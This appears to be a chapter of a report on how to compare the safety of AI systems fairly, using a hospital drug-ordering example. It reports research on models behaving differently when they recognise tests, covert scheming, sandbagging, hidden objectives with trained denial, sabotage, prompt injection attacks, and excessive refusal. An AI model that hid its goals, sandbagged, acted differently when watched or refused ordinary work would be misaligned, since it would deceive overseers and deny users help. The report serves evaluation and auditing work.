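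The number of trials limits how small a difference the assessor can detect. When none of 50 attacks succeeded against a model in Li and colleagues' tests, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true failure rate still reached 7 percent. The hospital is looking for much rarer failures. Suppose A's true rate is 4 dangerous orders in 10,000 and the rate for its improved version, A+, is 3 in 10,000. The assessor would need about 550,000 simulated orders for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

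Evaluators also need to combine the results of repeated trials by the same rule for every system. An attack that works 1 percent of the time looks negligible as an average, but an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If one developer reports the average and another reports whether any attempt succeeded, the second developer's system will look far more dangerous even if both are equally vulnerable.

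### Changing the scorer

Scoring is the hardest condition to equalise, because somebody has to decide whether an answer is harmful. Asking doctors which answer they prefer is not enough. In Elhassan and colleagues' data, GPT-OSS-120B, the model clinicians preferred most, failed on harmlessness in 18 percent of ratings, compared with 5 percent for DeepSeek-Chat, the third most preferred. Most developers use another language model as the judge, which is cheaper but introduces its own errors.

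*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) studied five popular tests of whether a model helps with harmful requests. Each test consists of a set of prompts and a scorer, which is a judge model with its instructions and its threshold for calling an answer unsafe. Khan and Hadfield-Menell collected answers from 13 open-source models to all five prompt sets, then ran every answer through all five scorers, giving 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer. The scorers disagreed, even though all five tests take their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI companies. The models cannot be the reason, since all the scorers judged the same answers.

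They then measured how much each model's unsafe rate varied when they changed only the scorer, and when they changed only the prompts. They used the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a set of numbers from their average. The median was 15.5 percentage points for changes of scorer and 9.9 for changes of prompts. Changing the scorer mattered more for 8 of the 13 models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive, not conclusive, because their sample was small.

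The largest disagreement came from a scorer that counts almost any answer as unsafe. It flagged 97 percent of answers to its own test's prompts, while the other four scorers flagged between 12 and 45 percent of the same answers. Without that scorer, some models' rankings were steady. Google's Gemma 2 stayed among the three safest models, and two models altered to stop refusing requests stayed among the four least safe. But a model that WiroAI had adapted for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions.

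Agreement also depended on the type of harm. Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared how the tests ranked the models for each type, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.84 for fraud and 0.29 for privacy. Scorers often disagreed about answers that explained a harmful practice without giving instructions for it. The hospital will therefore probably find it easier to score a tenfold overdose than to decide whether a summary reveals too much about a patient.

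Even the wording of the judge's instructions can change a result. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and gave them to one judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judge used each version to grade the same set of answers, which six models had given to 400 harmful requests. It rated 13.3 percent of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful under one version and 37.5 percent under another. Most of that variation came from requests involving copyright, where the rate changed by up to 40 percentage points. The rate for harassment did not change.

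The rankings changed much less than the rates. Zhang compared them using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently, which ranges from −1 to 1. The mean was 0.89. Six models make 15 pairs, so two versions of the instructions disagreed on average about slightly less than one pair. The disagreements mostly involved models with similar rates. For example, GLM-5 had a harmful rate of 7.9 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 5.8 under one version, while GLM-5 had 15.0 and Sonnet 16.8 under another. When Zhang repeatedly resampled the 400 requests, the order of those two models depended on the wording of the instructions in 84 percent of the samples.

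Neither study shows which scorer is right, because neither compared the scorers' verdicts with human ones. Even a good automated judge would not be enough for the hospital. If 4 of 10,000 orders are dangerous and the judge wrongly flags 1 percent of the safe ones, it will raise about 100 false alarms. Pharmacists would have to check every flagged order and a random sample of the rest, without knowing which system drafted each one.

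### Changing the surrounding software

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models directly and inside three scaffolds. The models answered questions from four tests covering social bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Gringras published the plan in advance and scored 60,112 answers. Two of the scaffolds changed the average score by less than one percentage point. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points.

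Map-reduce splits a question into parts, sends the parts to separate copies of the model, and combines their answers. Many of the test questions were multiple choice, and the splitting step usually dropped the answer options, so the copies were answering a different kind of question. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that changing questions from multiple choice to open-ended moved measured safety by about 5 to 20 points on most tests. Part of that difference may come from the scoring, because a program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model scored the open-ended ones.

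The map-reduce average also hid opposite effects. On the sycophancy questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower inside map-reduce than without it, and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. An assessor who tested both models without a scaffold and subtracted 7.3 points from each would be badly wrong about both. The hospital needs each model tested inside the software the hospital would run.

Gringras also estimated a generalizability coefficient for a single overall safety score. The coefficient runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of the variation in scores that comes from consistent differences between models, and would therefore reappear on a similar set of tests. The estimate was 0.25, which would mean that three-quarters of the variation came from something else, such as the choice of test. But the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.88, so the overall score could be anything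 from useless for ranking models to quite dependable. That uncertainty is reason enough not to approve or reject a system on such a score.

Claude Opus 4.6 was both one of the six models tested and the main tool Gringras used to build the tests. Excluding it did not change the finding about map-reduce, but Gringras still asks for an independent team to repeat the work with a different model. Zhang's study has the same problem, because the judge was also one of the models being tested.

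### Changing the hazard

Li and colleagues asked whether tests of different hazards rank models in the same order. They ran 12 models on four tests. AgentHarm measures whether an agent carries out harmful tasks on request. AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure vulnerability to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. ODCV-Bench measures whether an agent breaks legal or ethical rules to reach a performance target.

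They measured agreement with Kendall's W. Each test ranks the models, and the analyst adds up the ranks that each model received. If the tests agree, some models have low totals and others high ones. If they don't, the totals are all similar. For m tests and n models without ties,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)),

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total. Suppose three tests all rank three models in the same order. The totals are 3, 6 and 9, so S is 18 and W is 1. If instead each model comes first once, second once and third once, every total is 6 and W is 0.

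Li and colleagues found a W of 0.10 among the 11 models with complete results, with a p-value of 0.94, meaning that four random rankings would agree at least this well 94 percent of the time. Grok 4.20 had the worst scores on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the best on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 broke rules least often on ODCV-Bench, in 12 percent of runs, but attacks on it in AgentDojo succeeded 100 percent of the time.

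That result is weaker than it looks. Ten of the 12 models resisted every attack on InjecAgent, so that test could hardly rank them. The AgentDojo ranking may also be reversed. Li and colleagues calculate the attack success rate as one minus a "security" score, which is wrong if that score counts the attacks that succeeded rather than those a model resisted.

The results give some reason to suspect that the AgentDojo scale is inverted. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all have attack success rates of 100 percent on AgentDojo and zero on InjecAgent, although both tests use prompt injection. Li and colleagues attribute the 100 percent to highly capable models following every instruction, including injected ones. They also point out that the rankings were similar across most of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, but the same would be true if the scale were inverted. Llama 4 Maverick's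 results support the scale as published, since attacks on it succeeded 42 percent of the time on InjecAgent and 92 percent on AgentDojo.

The conclusion depends heavily on the direction of the AgentDojo scores. Recalculating W from the published rates gives about 0.19 with AgentDojo as printed, though this figure depends partly on how ties are treated. Reversing AgentDojo gives about 0.56, which would be moderate agreement. The same uncertainty affects any weighted combination of the four scores.

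### Stable ends and an unstable middle

The four studies conflict less than they appear to from their headline figures, because the researchers changed different things. Zhang changed only the wording of the judge's instructions, and the rankings barely moved. In a second analysis that also used different judge models, mean tau fell to 0.74, or about two disagreements in 15 pairs. Khan and Hadfield-Menell changed whole prompt sets and scorers, and models in the middle moved several places. Li and colleagues changed the hazard itself and found no agreement. As one would expect, the rankings agreed less when the changes to the test were larger, though this pattern is only rough because the studies used different models and statistics.

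Models at the extremes usually keep their ranks because moderate measurement errors are too small to cancel out a large difference in safety. But some of this stability is less impressive than it sounds. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's least safe models included some that people had deliberately altered to stop refusing, so almost any scorer would rank them near the bottom. Zhang also describes the safest model, MiniMax M2, as stable, but it swapped places with GPT-4.1 in about half of the resamples. Only DeepSeek V3, at the unsafe end, was clearly separate from the rest.

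Tests of different hazards can rank the systems differently and all be accurate. A could be the best of the three systems at avoiding overdoses and the worst at noticing allergies, so the assessor should report results for each hazard separately. Disagreement between two tests of the same hazard is more worrying, because at least one of them must be measuring something else. If A and B change places whenever the assessor replaces one reasonable judge with another, the assessor should leave them unranked on that hazard.

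### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published results from running their own safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models, and said it was not aiming for an "apples-to-apples" comparison. Each company had designed its tests around its own models, which it knew far better than its rival's.

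One of OpenAI's tests measured whether a model would follow its developer's instructions when a user tried to persuade it not to. Human attackers had found the prompts by attacking OpenAI's models, and OpenAI then reused them on Claude. The Claude models did slightly better than o3, OpenAI's strongest model on this test, but Claude may have had weaknesses that nobody had looked for.

Another test used about 20 variations on each of 60 forbidden questions, such as translating the question or putting it in the past tense. The Claude models scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models that reason before answering. OpenAI staff read the answers and concluded that most of the gap came from errors by the automatic grader. The grader made mistakes on every model's answers, but more often on Claude's, because it tended to misgrade answers that redirected a request instead of refusing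 it bluntly. In one case, a landlord asked for a polite way to turn away families and disabled people. Opus 4 listed lawful screening criteria, and the grader marked this as a failure.

The exercise did support some broad conclusions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reported that both companies found that reasoning models resisted attempts to bypass their safeguards, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. A difference found in both companies' separate tests is more credible than a small gap found in only one.

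In 2026 Anthropic ran the same set of simulations on models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Using the same simulations for every model removes many differences in method, but Anthropic, which wrote them, competes with the other developers. An independent assessor would not have this conflict of interest, though it would know less about where each system is likely to fail.

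### Weakness that passes for safety

When OpenAI's testers translated harmful requests into less common languages such as Guaraní, the Claude models sometimes gave no harmful answer, apparently because they had not understood the question rather than out of caution. Similarly, an agent that can't work out how to send an email will never send a dangerous one. Li and colleagues use the phrase "security by incompetence" for this kind of result.

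Ordinary scoring can reward such weakness. Shaik, Li and Luo tested 26 small language models on five sets of safety and bias questions in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026). On most of the sets, a harmful answer scored 0, a safe one 1 and an unclear one, which could be gibberish, 0.5. Suppose one model refuses half of the harmful requests and helps with the other half, while another produces gibberish every time. Both average 0.5, but only the first has helped anyone do harm. The researchers found that unclear answers were common, especially when the output was poor or the question complicated, and that scoring these answers differently changed the rankings substantially.

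The assessor can detect this by giving each system harmless versions of the same tasks. Suppose A and B each receive 10,000 doctors' notes. A drafts 9,500 orders, of which 4 are dangerous, and B drafts 4,000, of which 2 are dangerous. B has half as many dangerous orders, but its rate is 5 per 10,000 orders drafted, against A's 4.2. Someone has to write the 6,000 orders that B left undone, and that person will make mistakes too. Li and colleagues recommend comparing the safety of systems that are equally good at harmless work. That is not always possible with three products on the market, but the assessor can at least report both figures.

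Evaluators should check for excessive caution in the same way. In OpenAI's tests of whether models make up facts, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions. Refusing helped them avoid many false statements, but a hospital system that refused 70 percent of orders would be of little use.

A system's weakness can still be a reason to consider it safe, as in Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to scheme. But the next update may remove that weakness, so a developer who relies on it should have to test again whenever the model improves.

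### Models that recognise a test

An assessor can give two models the same cases but cannot make them equally likely to detect that the cases are artificial. A model that detects this may behave better than it would with a real patient. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests, citing work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its own o3.

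A model's awareness that it is being tested also makes improvements hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes tests, conducted with the testing organisation Apollo Research, for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts task-relevant information. The tests revealed problematic behaviour in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. But OpenAI warns that results may be misleading as models get better at noticing an evaluation. If covert actions become rarer after training, the model may have become more honest or better at spotting the test.

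A simple calculation shows how this can distort a comparison. Suppose A and B both draft a harmful order in 2 percent of certain cases that they take to be real, and never do so when they recognise a test. If r is the share of test cases that a model recognises, its measured rate is

(1 − r) × 2 percent.

If A recognises 80 percent of the cases as tests and B recognises 20 percent, A's measured rate is 0.4 percent and B's is 1.6 percent. B looks four times as dangerous, although patients would face the same risk from either. The assessor could correct the figures if they knew how often each system recognised a test, but a model can recognise one without mentioning it.

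The best available remedy is to make test cases hard to tell apart from real work. The hospital could run all three systems on its live notes for a month while doctors kept writing the actual orders, so that no draft reached a patient. The assessor could compare each system's failure rate on these notes with its rate on the simulated ones. A higher rate on live notes might mean the system had recognised the simulations, though it might also mean real notes are harder to read. This method won't help much with rare failures, since a month on a few wards may produce only a few thousand orders.

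C's gate applies the same rule to every order, whether or not the language model detects a test. The assessor can test the gate separately by entering doses directly. But the gate only checks dose limits, so C's model could still behave differently in a test when choosing a drug or reading an allergy record.

### Checks before publishing a comparison

Before trusting a test, the assessor should try it on something that could not deserve a good score. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) examined tests in which a model sees a photograph and a request and has to judge whether the situation is safe. In one of these tests, the unsafe photographs tended to be larger. A rule that called a photograph unsafe if its longer side exceeded 640 pixels was right 82 percent of the time, which tied or beat six of seven commercial models. On a corrected set of photographs, the rule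 did no better than chance. The hospital could run a similar check with a program that only counts the words in each note. If the program scores well, the dangerous notes are probably longer than the safe ones.

Including a deliberately unsafe system is also useful, because it should come last. An agent built to obey every injected instruction should have an attack success rate near 100 percent on AgentDojo, so testing one would quickly settle the doubt about that benchmark. The assessor can also enter the same system twice under different names. If the two copies' results differ by as much as those of A and B, the gap between A and B means very little.

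This checklist covers the main conditions. If one of the warning signs appears, the assessor should find the cause or leave the affected systems unranked.

| Condition | What to do before testing | Sign that something has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Fix the version, settings and safeguards that the hospital would buy | A system behaves differently through a customer account |
| Tools and software | Plan one standard set-up and one chosen by each developer | The ranking reverses between the two |
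| Cases | Give every system the same notes | One system's failures come mainly from cases the others never saw |
| Effort | Allow the same time and budget for new attacks on each system | Most of the attacks come from work on one system |
| Scoring | Have pharmacists check a blind sample from every system | The judge makes more errors about one system, or nearly all scores are 0 or 100 percent |
| Trials | Choose the number of trials and the rule for combining them | Two copies of one system differ as much as two rivals |
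| Ability | Prepare a harmless version of each task | The system that looks safest also completes the fewest tasks |
| Test recognition | Include recent notes from real wards | Failures become more common as the cases become more realistic |

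## Giving credit for interpretability and formal proof

Running A, B and C on the same notes would give the hospital an estimate of d for each, but it would leave out most of the evidence that two of the developers can offer. B's developer has looked inside its model, and C's developer has a proof. The assessor has to decide how much of the testing, if any, either kind of evidence can replace.

A proof can replace tests of the exact property it covers, once someone has separately checked that the property matters to patients and that the running program matches the proof. Inspection can show testers where to look, but it can't yet replace tests because nobody can reliably say how often it misses a flaw.

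### What an inspection looks for

Suppose an inspector wants to know whether B's model detects a penicillin allergy. As the model processes a patient's record, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. The inspector collects the activations for many records that mention the allergy and many that don't, then looks for a pattern that separates the two groups. The simplest tool is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results. If the total is high for allergic patients and low for the others, the activations contain information about the allergy.

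The model may still not use that information. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network. The inspector therefore erases the pattern and checks whether the model's orders change, as they did for B.

The experiment does not measure how often the system misses an allergy. The pattern might not appear when a doctor abbreviates "penicillin" or mentions the allergy on page nine. The assessor still has to run the system on such notes, though the inspector can help by picking out those where the pattern is weak.

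Searching for a hidden goal is harder, because the inspector doesn't know which pattern to look for. Some tools try to describe a model's activations without a target chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder splits them into a large set of features, few of them active at once, and a person or a language model labels each feature. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

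A newer tool is the natural language autoencoder, introduced by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One model turns a list of activations, h, into a short text. A second model reads only the text and tries to rebuild the list, producing ĥ. Researchers train the pair to bring ĥ as close to h as possible, and score it by the share of variation it explains:

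1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. The tools in the study scored 0.6 to 0.8.

The tool's descriptions can be useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in other languages.

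Text with a good score can still be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the tool made false claims about the passage the model was reading at a substantial rate, and that training did not reduce this rate. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and a claim that recurred at several neighbouring words was more likely to be true. An inspector can check claims about the passage against the passage itself, but has no similar way to check claims about what the model was thinking.

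The tool also gives evidence of whether a model recognises a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 words or word fragments from each of Opus 4.6's answers and counted the answer as "aware" if the description of any of them referred to a test. More than 5 percent of answers counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. Of 50 real coding sessions, 2 counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations.

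The researchers warn that these figures are only relative. The hospital could use them to see whether A recognises simulated notes more often than real ones, but not to correct A's measured failure rate.

### Detection rates and false alarms

B's developer looked for a hidden goal and found none. The strength of that evidence depends on the detection rate, the share of models with hidden goals that the inspection would flag. B's clean result is stronger evidence if the inspection would flag 90 of 100 such models than if it would flag only 13 and miss the other 87.

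The false-alarm rate, the share of sound models that the inspection flags, matters as much as the detection rate. An inspector who flags every model has a perfect detection rate but hasn't distinguished flawed models from sound ones. An assessor needs both rates to work out how far a clean result for B should lower the probability of a flaw.

Nobody knows which commercial models have hidden goals, so researchers estimate these rates by having one team train a flaw into a model and another team try to find it without knowing what it is.

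### Searching for planted flaws

Anthropic established the method in 2025 with *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Researchers trained a model on documents about an invented Oxford paper that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. One bias favoured chocolate in recipes, and a more harmful one discouraged advising users to see a doctor.

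*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, without access to its weights or training data. An outside assessor may well be in the same position.

AI agents did less well on the same model. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single agent succeeded in 13 percent of attempts, partly because agents became fixated on their first ideas. When researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 percent. Both figures may be too high, because Anthropic also used this model to develop the agents.

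Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the 2025 model with their new tool. Earlier agents had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder only when its training data included the invented documents, so the autoencoder may have helped partly by letting them search for incriminating text. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could succeed without that data. But the results depended on the layer, because a tool trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models, while one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through did not. An inspector facing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

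None of these games included a sound model, so they could not measure false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a study led by AISI, did include some. A red team prepared five models. Two had learned to underperform on certain tests unless a password appeared in the prompt. The other three were sound but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team of three or four people then spent 160 person-hours looking for the underperformers. They had access to the models' activations but were not allowed to train the models. They caught one underperformer, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three sound models.

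With 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, the blue team still classified only two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct demonstration from the relevant test restored full performance in every underperforming model. But it also improved some of the sound models, so a jump in performance did not prove that a model had been underperforming.

A month later Anthropic published a much better result. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which one researcher, working with an automated auditing agent, had two hours to judge five models. The researcher identified all three saboteurs and cleared both sound models. These saboteurs had not been trained to conceal themselves, which probably explains much of the difference from Taylor and colleagues' game. The evidence was also behavioural, drawn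 from about 2,100 test conversations the agent had produced. The agent's own reports and scores exposed only one saboteur, because averaging over so many conversations hid the few damning ones.

*AuditBench* is the largest of these studies, with 56 models, each of which has one of 14 hidden behaviours and has learned to deny it. An AI agent made 16 attempts to identify each model's behaviour with each set of tools, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts with ordinary chat. Its success rate rose to 58 percent with the best additional tool, a behavioural one in which a second model writes varied openings for the target to continue.

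Tools that read or altered activations raised average success on the easiest models from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On the models with the strongest training against confession, they lowered success by nearly four percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often ignored good evidence or followed false leads. Every model in the set has a planted behaviour, so *AuditBench* does not measure the false-alarm rate.

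### Why planted flaws may mislead

The detection rate depends heavily on how researchers planted the flaw. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to have harmless quirks, such as preferring Italian food. They used several training methods, adjusted so that each quirk appeared about equally often under each method. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1 percent of the time in models trained on it directly, but only 16.3 percent in models that learned it by imitating another model's answers. The rate was 10.8 percent when the researchers mixed the quirk into one stage of a model's ordinary training, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise.

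The most successful inspections also generally compared the altered model with a reference model, usually the original, but B's inspector may have no sound version of B to use as a reference.

Planting a flaw in a model can damage it in other ways. *How to train your model organism* (2026) compares two models that show the same planted behaviour 71 percent of the time, but one chats normally while the other repeats itself. An inspector who finds something wrong with the second model may have detected this damage rather than the planted flaw.

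*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied mistakes that models make on their own, rather than planted flaws. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in one of 30. They then asked AI agents to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also use a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder. None of the three tools improved the predictions, although all three had helped in games with planted flaws.

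This result is a good reason not to assume that a detection rate from planted flaws will hold for natural ones. It doesn't show that inspection is useless for finding hidden goals, because the researchers weren't looking for them. They also barred the agents from altering activations, so they didn't test methods like the one B's developer used to erase the allergy pattern.

The newest tests leave a similar gap. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to infer facts such as an essay writer's native language. The model usually did better with the autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations than with the essay itself, so the tool had revealed knowledge that the model couldn't otherwise report. Claude Opus 4.8 could infer much more from the text alone, so the tool had less to add. Bazzani and Mossing conclude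 that such tests won't transfer to sufficiently capable models, which are the ones an assessor would most want to inspect. They also found that longer training made the tool worse at some auditing tasks, so a detection rate applies only to the model and the version of the tool that were tested.

The fairest check for B would be for outsiders to plant several kinds of flaw in copies of the model, using several training methods, and give B's inspectors these copies mixed with sound ones. Until someone does this, the assessor should record B's search as supporting evidence and leave the chance that B has a hidden goal as "not estimated".

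### Inspecting different architectures

Most inspection tools come from work on transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier words. A state-space model, such as Mamba, instead keeps a running summary that it updates with each word. A tool that traces attention can't be used on a pure state-space model, which has no attention mechanism. Barez and colleagues list transferring tools to architectures other than transformers among the field's open problems.

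Studies of Mamba give mixed evidence on whether inspection methods transfer from transformers. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) found that nearly all the features in a Mamba model had a close match in a transformer, and concluded that the methods would probably transfer. But the transformer's autoencoder had 32,768 features and Mamba's had 12,288, so each Mamba feature had more chances of a match. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) compared circuits in the two architectures and found a similarity of 0.78 in activations but only 0.23 in function. The two findings are compatible if both kinds of model represent similar concepts but use them differently. An inspector who found an allergy pattern in a Mamba model would therefore have to repeat the erasing experiment on that model.

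Results do not always carry over between transformers either. When Szablewski and colleagues switched from one small transformer to another, the training methods sometimes ranked differently by difficulty. A natural language autoencoder also starts as a copy of the model it will describe, so each model needs its own. Inspecting two systems for the same number of hours does not make their problems equally likely to be found.

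Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes it easier for anyone with access to inspect. In Treutlein and colleagues' game, one of the saboteurs wrote that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic and that the request might be a test.

Other systems, such as C's gate and image classifiers, compute a result without writing out any reasoning. Language models can also skip the written steps, as when Bazzani and Mossing told Qwen3-8B to answer maths problems with only a number. When a model does write out its reasoning, the text may not reveal what caused the answer, and Karvonen and colleagues found natural examples of this. The assessor should mark a system without written reasoning "not applicable" on this check, because a pass would give it credit when there was nothing to check.

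### What a proof leaves open

C's theorem covers every possible order x:

if the gate passes x, then dose(x) ≤ limit(drug(x))

Simulated orders could not establish this, because testers can try only some of the cases. But the theorem protects patients only if two assumptions hold.

One assumption behind C's proof is that the specification, the property its engineers proved, captures the harm. A limit on each order does not prevent two permitted doses from being given an hour apart, and a dose within the adult limit can still be dangerous for a child or someone with failing kidneys. A specification can also hold for trivial reasons, since a gate that blocked every order would satisfy C's theorem.

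*Containment Verification* (2026), which develops proofs about what an AI agent can do to the outside world, describes how a proof can pass every automatic check yet leave the running system unmonitored. This happens when part of the safety condition is empty, meaning that it applies to no situation that can arise. The paper proposes an extra check for such empty parts.

The other assumption is that the mathematical description matches the running system. The central theorem in *Containment Verification* guarantees safety for an abstract machine with defined states and actions, but not for the Python program that implements the machine. The theorem also requires every outside action to go through one verified boundary. If the agent can reach the network by another route, or the hardware fails, the theorem no longer applies. The hospital would have the same problem if a nurse's tablet could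 send orders around the gate, or if other software changed milligrams to micrograms after the gate had checked the dose.

This method cannot verify some properties. *Containment Verification* excludes truthfulness and manipulation because a verifier would have to interpret what the model's words mean. C's developer can prove that a dose is under the limit, but not that the accompanying explanation is honest.

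### The case for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious case for proof. It proposes giving AI systems "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

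They argue that testing alone cannot give enough assurance for systems whose failures could be catastrophic, because it can never cover every situation. Their proposal goes further than C's theorem, which covers only the gate. For the hospital, the world model would have to describe how doses affect patients, and the verifier might prove that the chance of serious harm is below one in 100,000.

Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and that no one can model bodies or societies precisely enough for a proof to guarantee much about them. Supporters of formal verification reply that the model does not have to be exact, because it can include probabilities and err on the side of caution, and the system can switch to a simple safe mode when observations contradict the model. They also point out that a verifier can check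 a proposed action without analysing the whole neural network that proposed it. These replies are convincing for a drug pump with a known range of doses and sensors that detect trouble in time, but much less so for a general assistant, because nobody has a usable model of everything its advice might lead people to do.

Another objection is that no fixed verifier can certify every case in which a system complies with a policy, as *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues from results related to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. That rules out a universal checker, but it does not stop engineers from designing a gate simple enough that they can prove the property they need.

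Since 2024, AI systems have become able to write long computer-checked proofs in days or weeks that might once have taken specialists years. This helps somewhat with the match between description and system, because engineers can verify more of the surrounding software and repeat the proof after each update. It helps little with the specification. AI can check a specification for contradictions and suggest missing cases, but someone still has to decide which doses are dangerous for which patients. A proof of the wrong property may even do harm if buyers take it as a sign that the system is safe.

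### How aviation lets proof replace tests

Aviation regulators already let some developers submit proofs in place of tests. The relevant standard, DO-178, lists what developers of aircraft software must demonstrate at each stage, from system requirements to the finished program. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that in the two decades after version B appeared in 1992, no deaths were attributed to software that failed to implement its requirements. However, some projects spent up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development.

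DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, was published in late 2011 with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333. The supplement lets developers replace testing with proof for some objectives and not others. For example, they may prove that a function produces the right output for every permitted input, but still test how the finished program behaves on the aircraft's computer.

Substitution brings extra duties. Testers normally measure which parts of a program their tests have run. A part that never runs suggests a missing test, an incomplete requirement or code that shouldn't be there. A proof does not run the program, so DO-333 replaces this measurement with four other duties:

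| What the developer has to show | What it might mean for C's gate |
|---|---|
| The proof covers each requirement in full, and every assumption is justified | Every dose reaches the gate in milligrams |
| The requirements are complete, with an output for every input condition | The gate has a rule for drugs missing from the table |
| No output depends on data it shouldn't | The model's written explanation cannot influence the gate |
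| The program has no code without a requirement | No leftover test mode lets every order through |

DO-333 requires developers to look for unneeded code by review or some other non-formal analysis, because a practical proof tool would miss some of it. Developers who prove a property of source code also have to show that the property still holds after a compiler translates the code into the program the aircraft runs.

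Airbus began moving proof from research into production in 2001. Its engineers write the detailed requirements for a small piece of code as logical conditions on its inputs and outputs. Once they have written the code, a tool tries to prove that it meets those conditions. This method replaced some tests of critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. Under version B, Airbus had to negotiate approval with the certification authorities. Airbus still tests how the pieces work together, because it writes the higher-level requirements in ordinary language. Moy and Ledinot report that the method takes less effort overall than testing each piece, mainly because it makes maintenance easier.

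Dassault's experience is weaker support for substitution. The company experimented with proof on flight-control software for its Falcon business jets, to show that abnormal inputs could not break a few hundred internal conditions. The analysis took about a person-month to set up and then saved about a person-month per software release. But Dassault had previously checked these conditions by manual argument, so the proof replaced human analysis, not a test. The article's five authors include employees of Airbus, Dassault and AdaCore, which makes verification tools, so they had an interest in presenting the method as cost-effective.

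NASA commissioned a study from Boeing and Rockwell Collins in 2012 because it expected companies to need more guidance than the DO-333 supplement offered. In *DO-333 Case Studies*, Cofer and Miller applied three kinds of formal method to the same flight guidance system and showed which evidence each could contribute. They did not attempt a complete certification, so the study illustrates how to use the supplement but not whether a regulator would accept the result.

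### What carries over to AI

Aviation had agreed on its objectives long before DO-333 allowed formal proofs to replace tests. A regulator could name the objective that a proof would meet, and engineers had years of experience with the tests it would replace. AI has no comparable list of objectives, and nobody has settled which tests a proof should replace. If C's developer asks for credit today, the hospital first has to write down its claim, hazards and planned tests.

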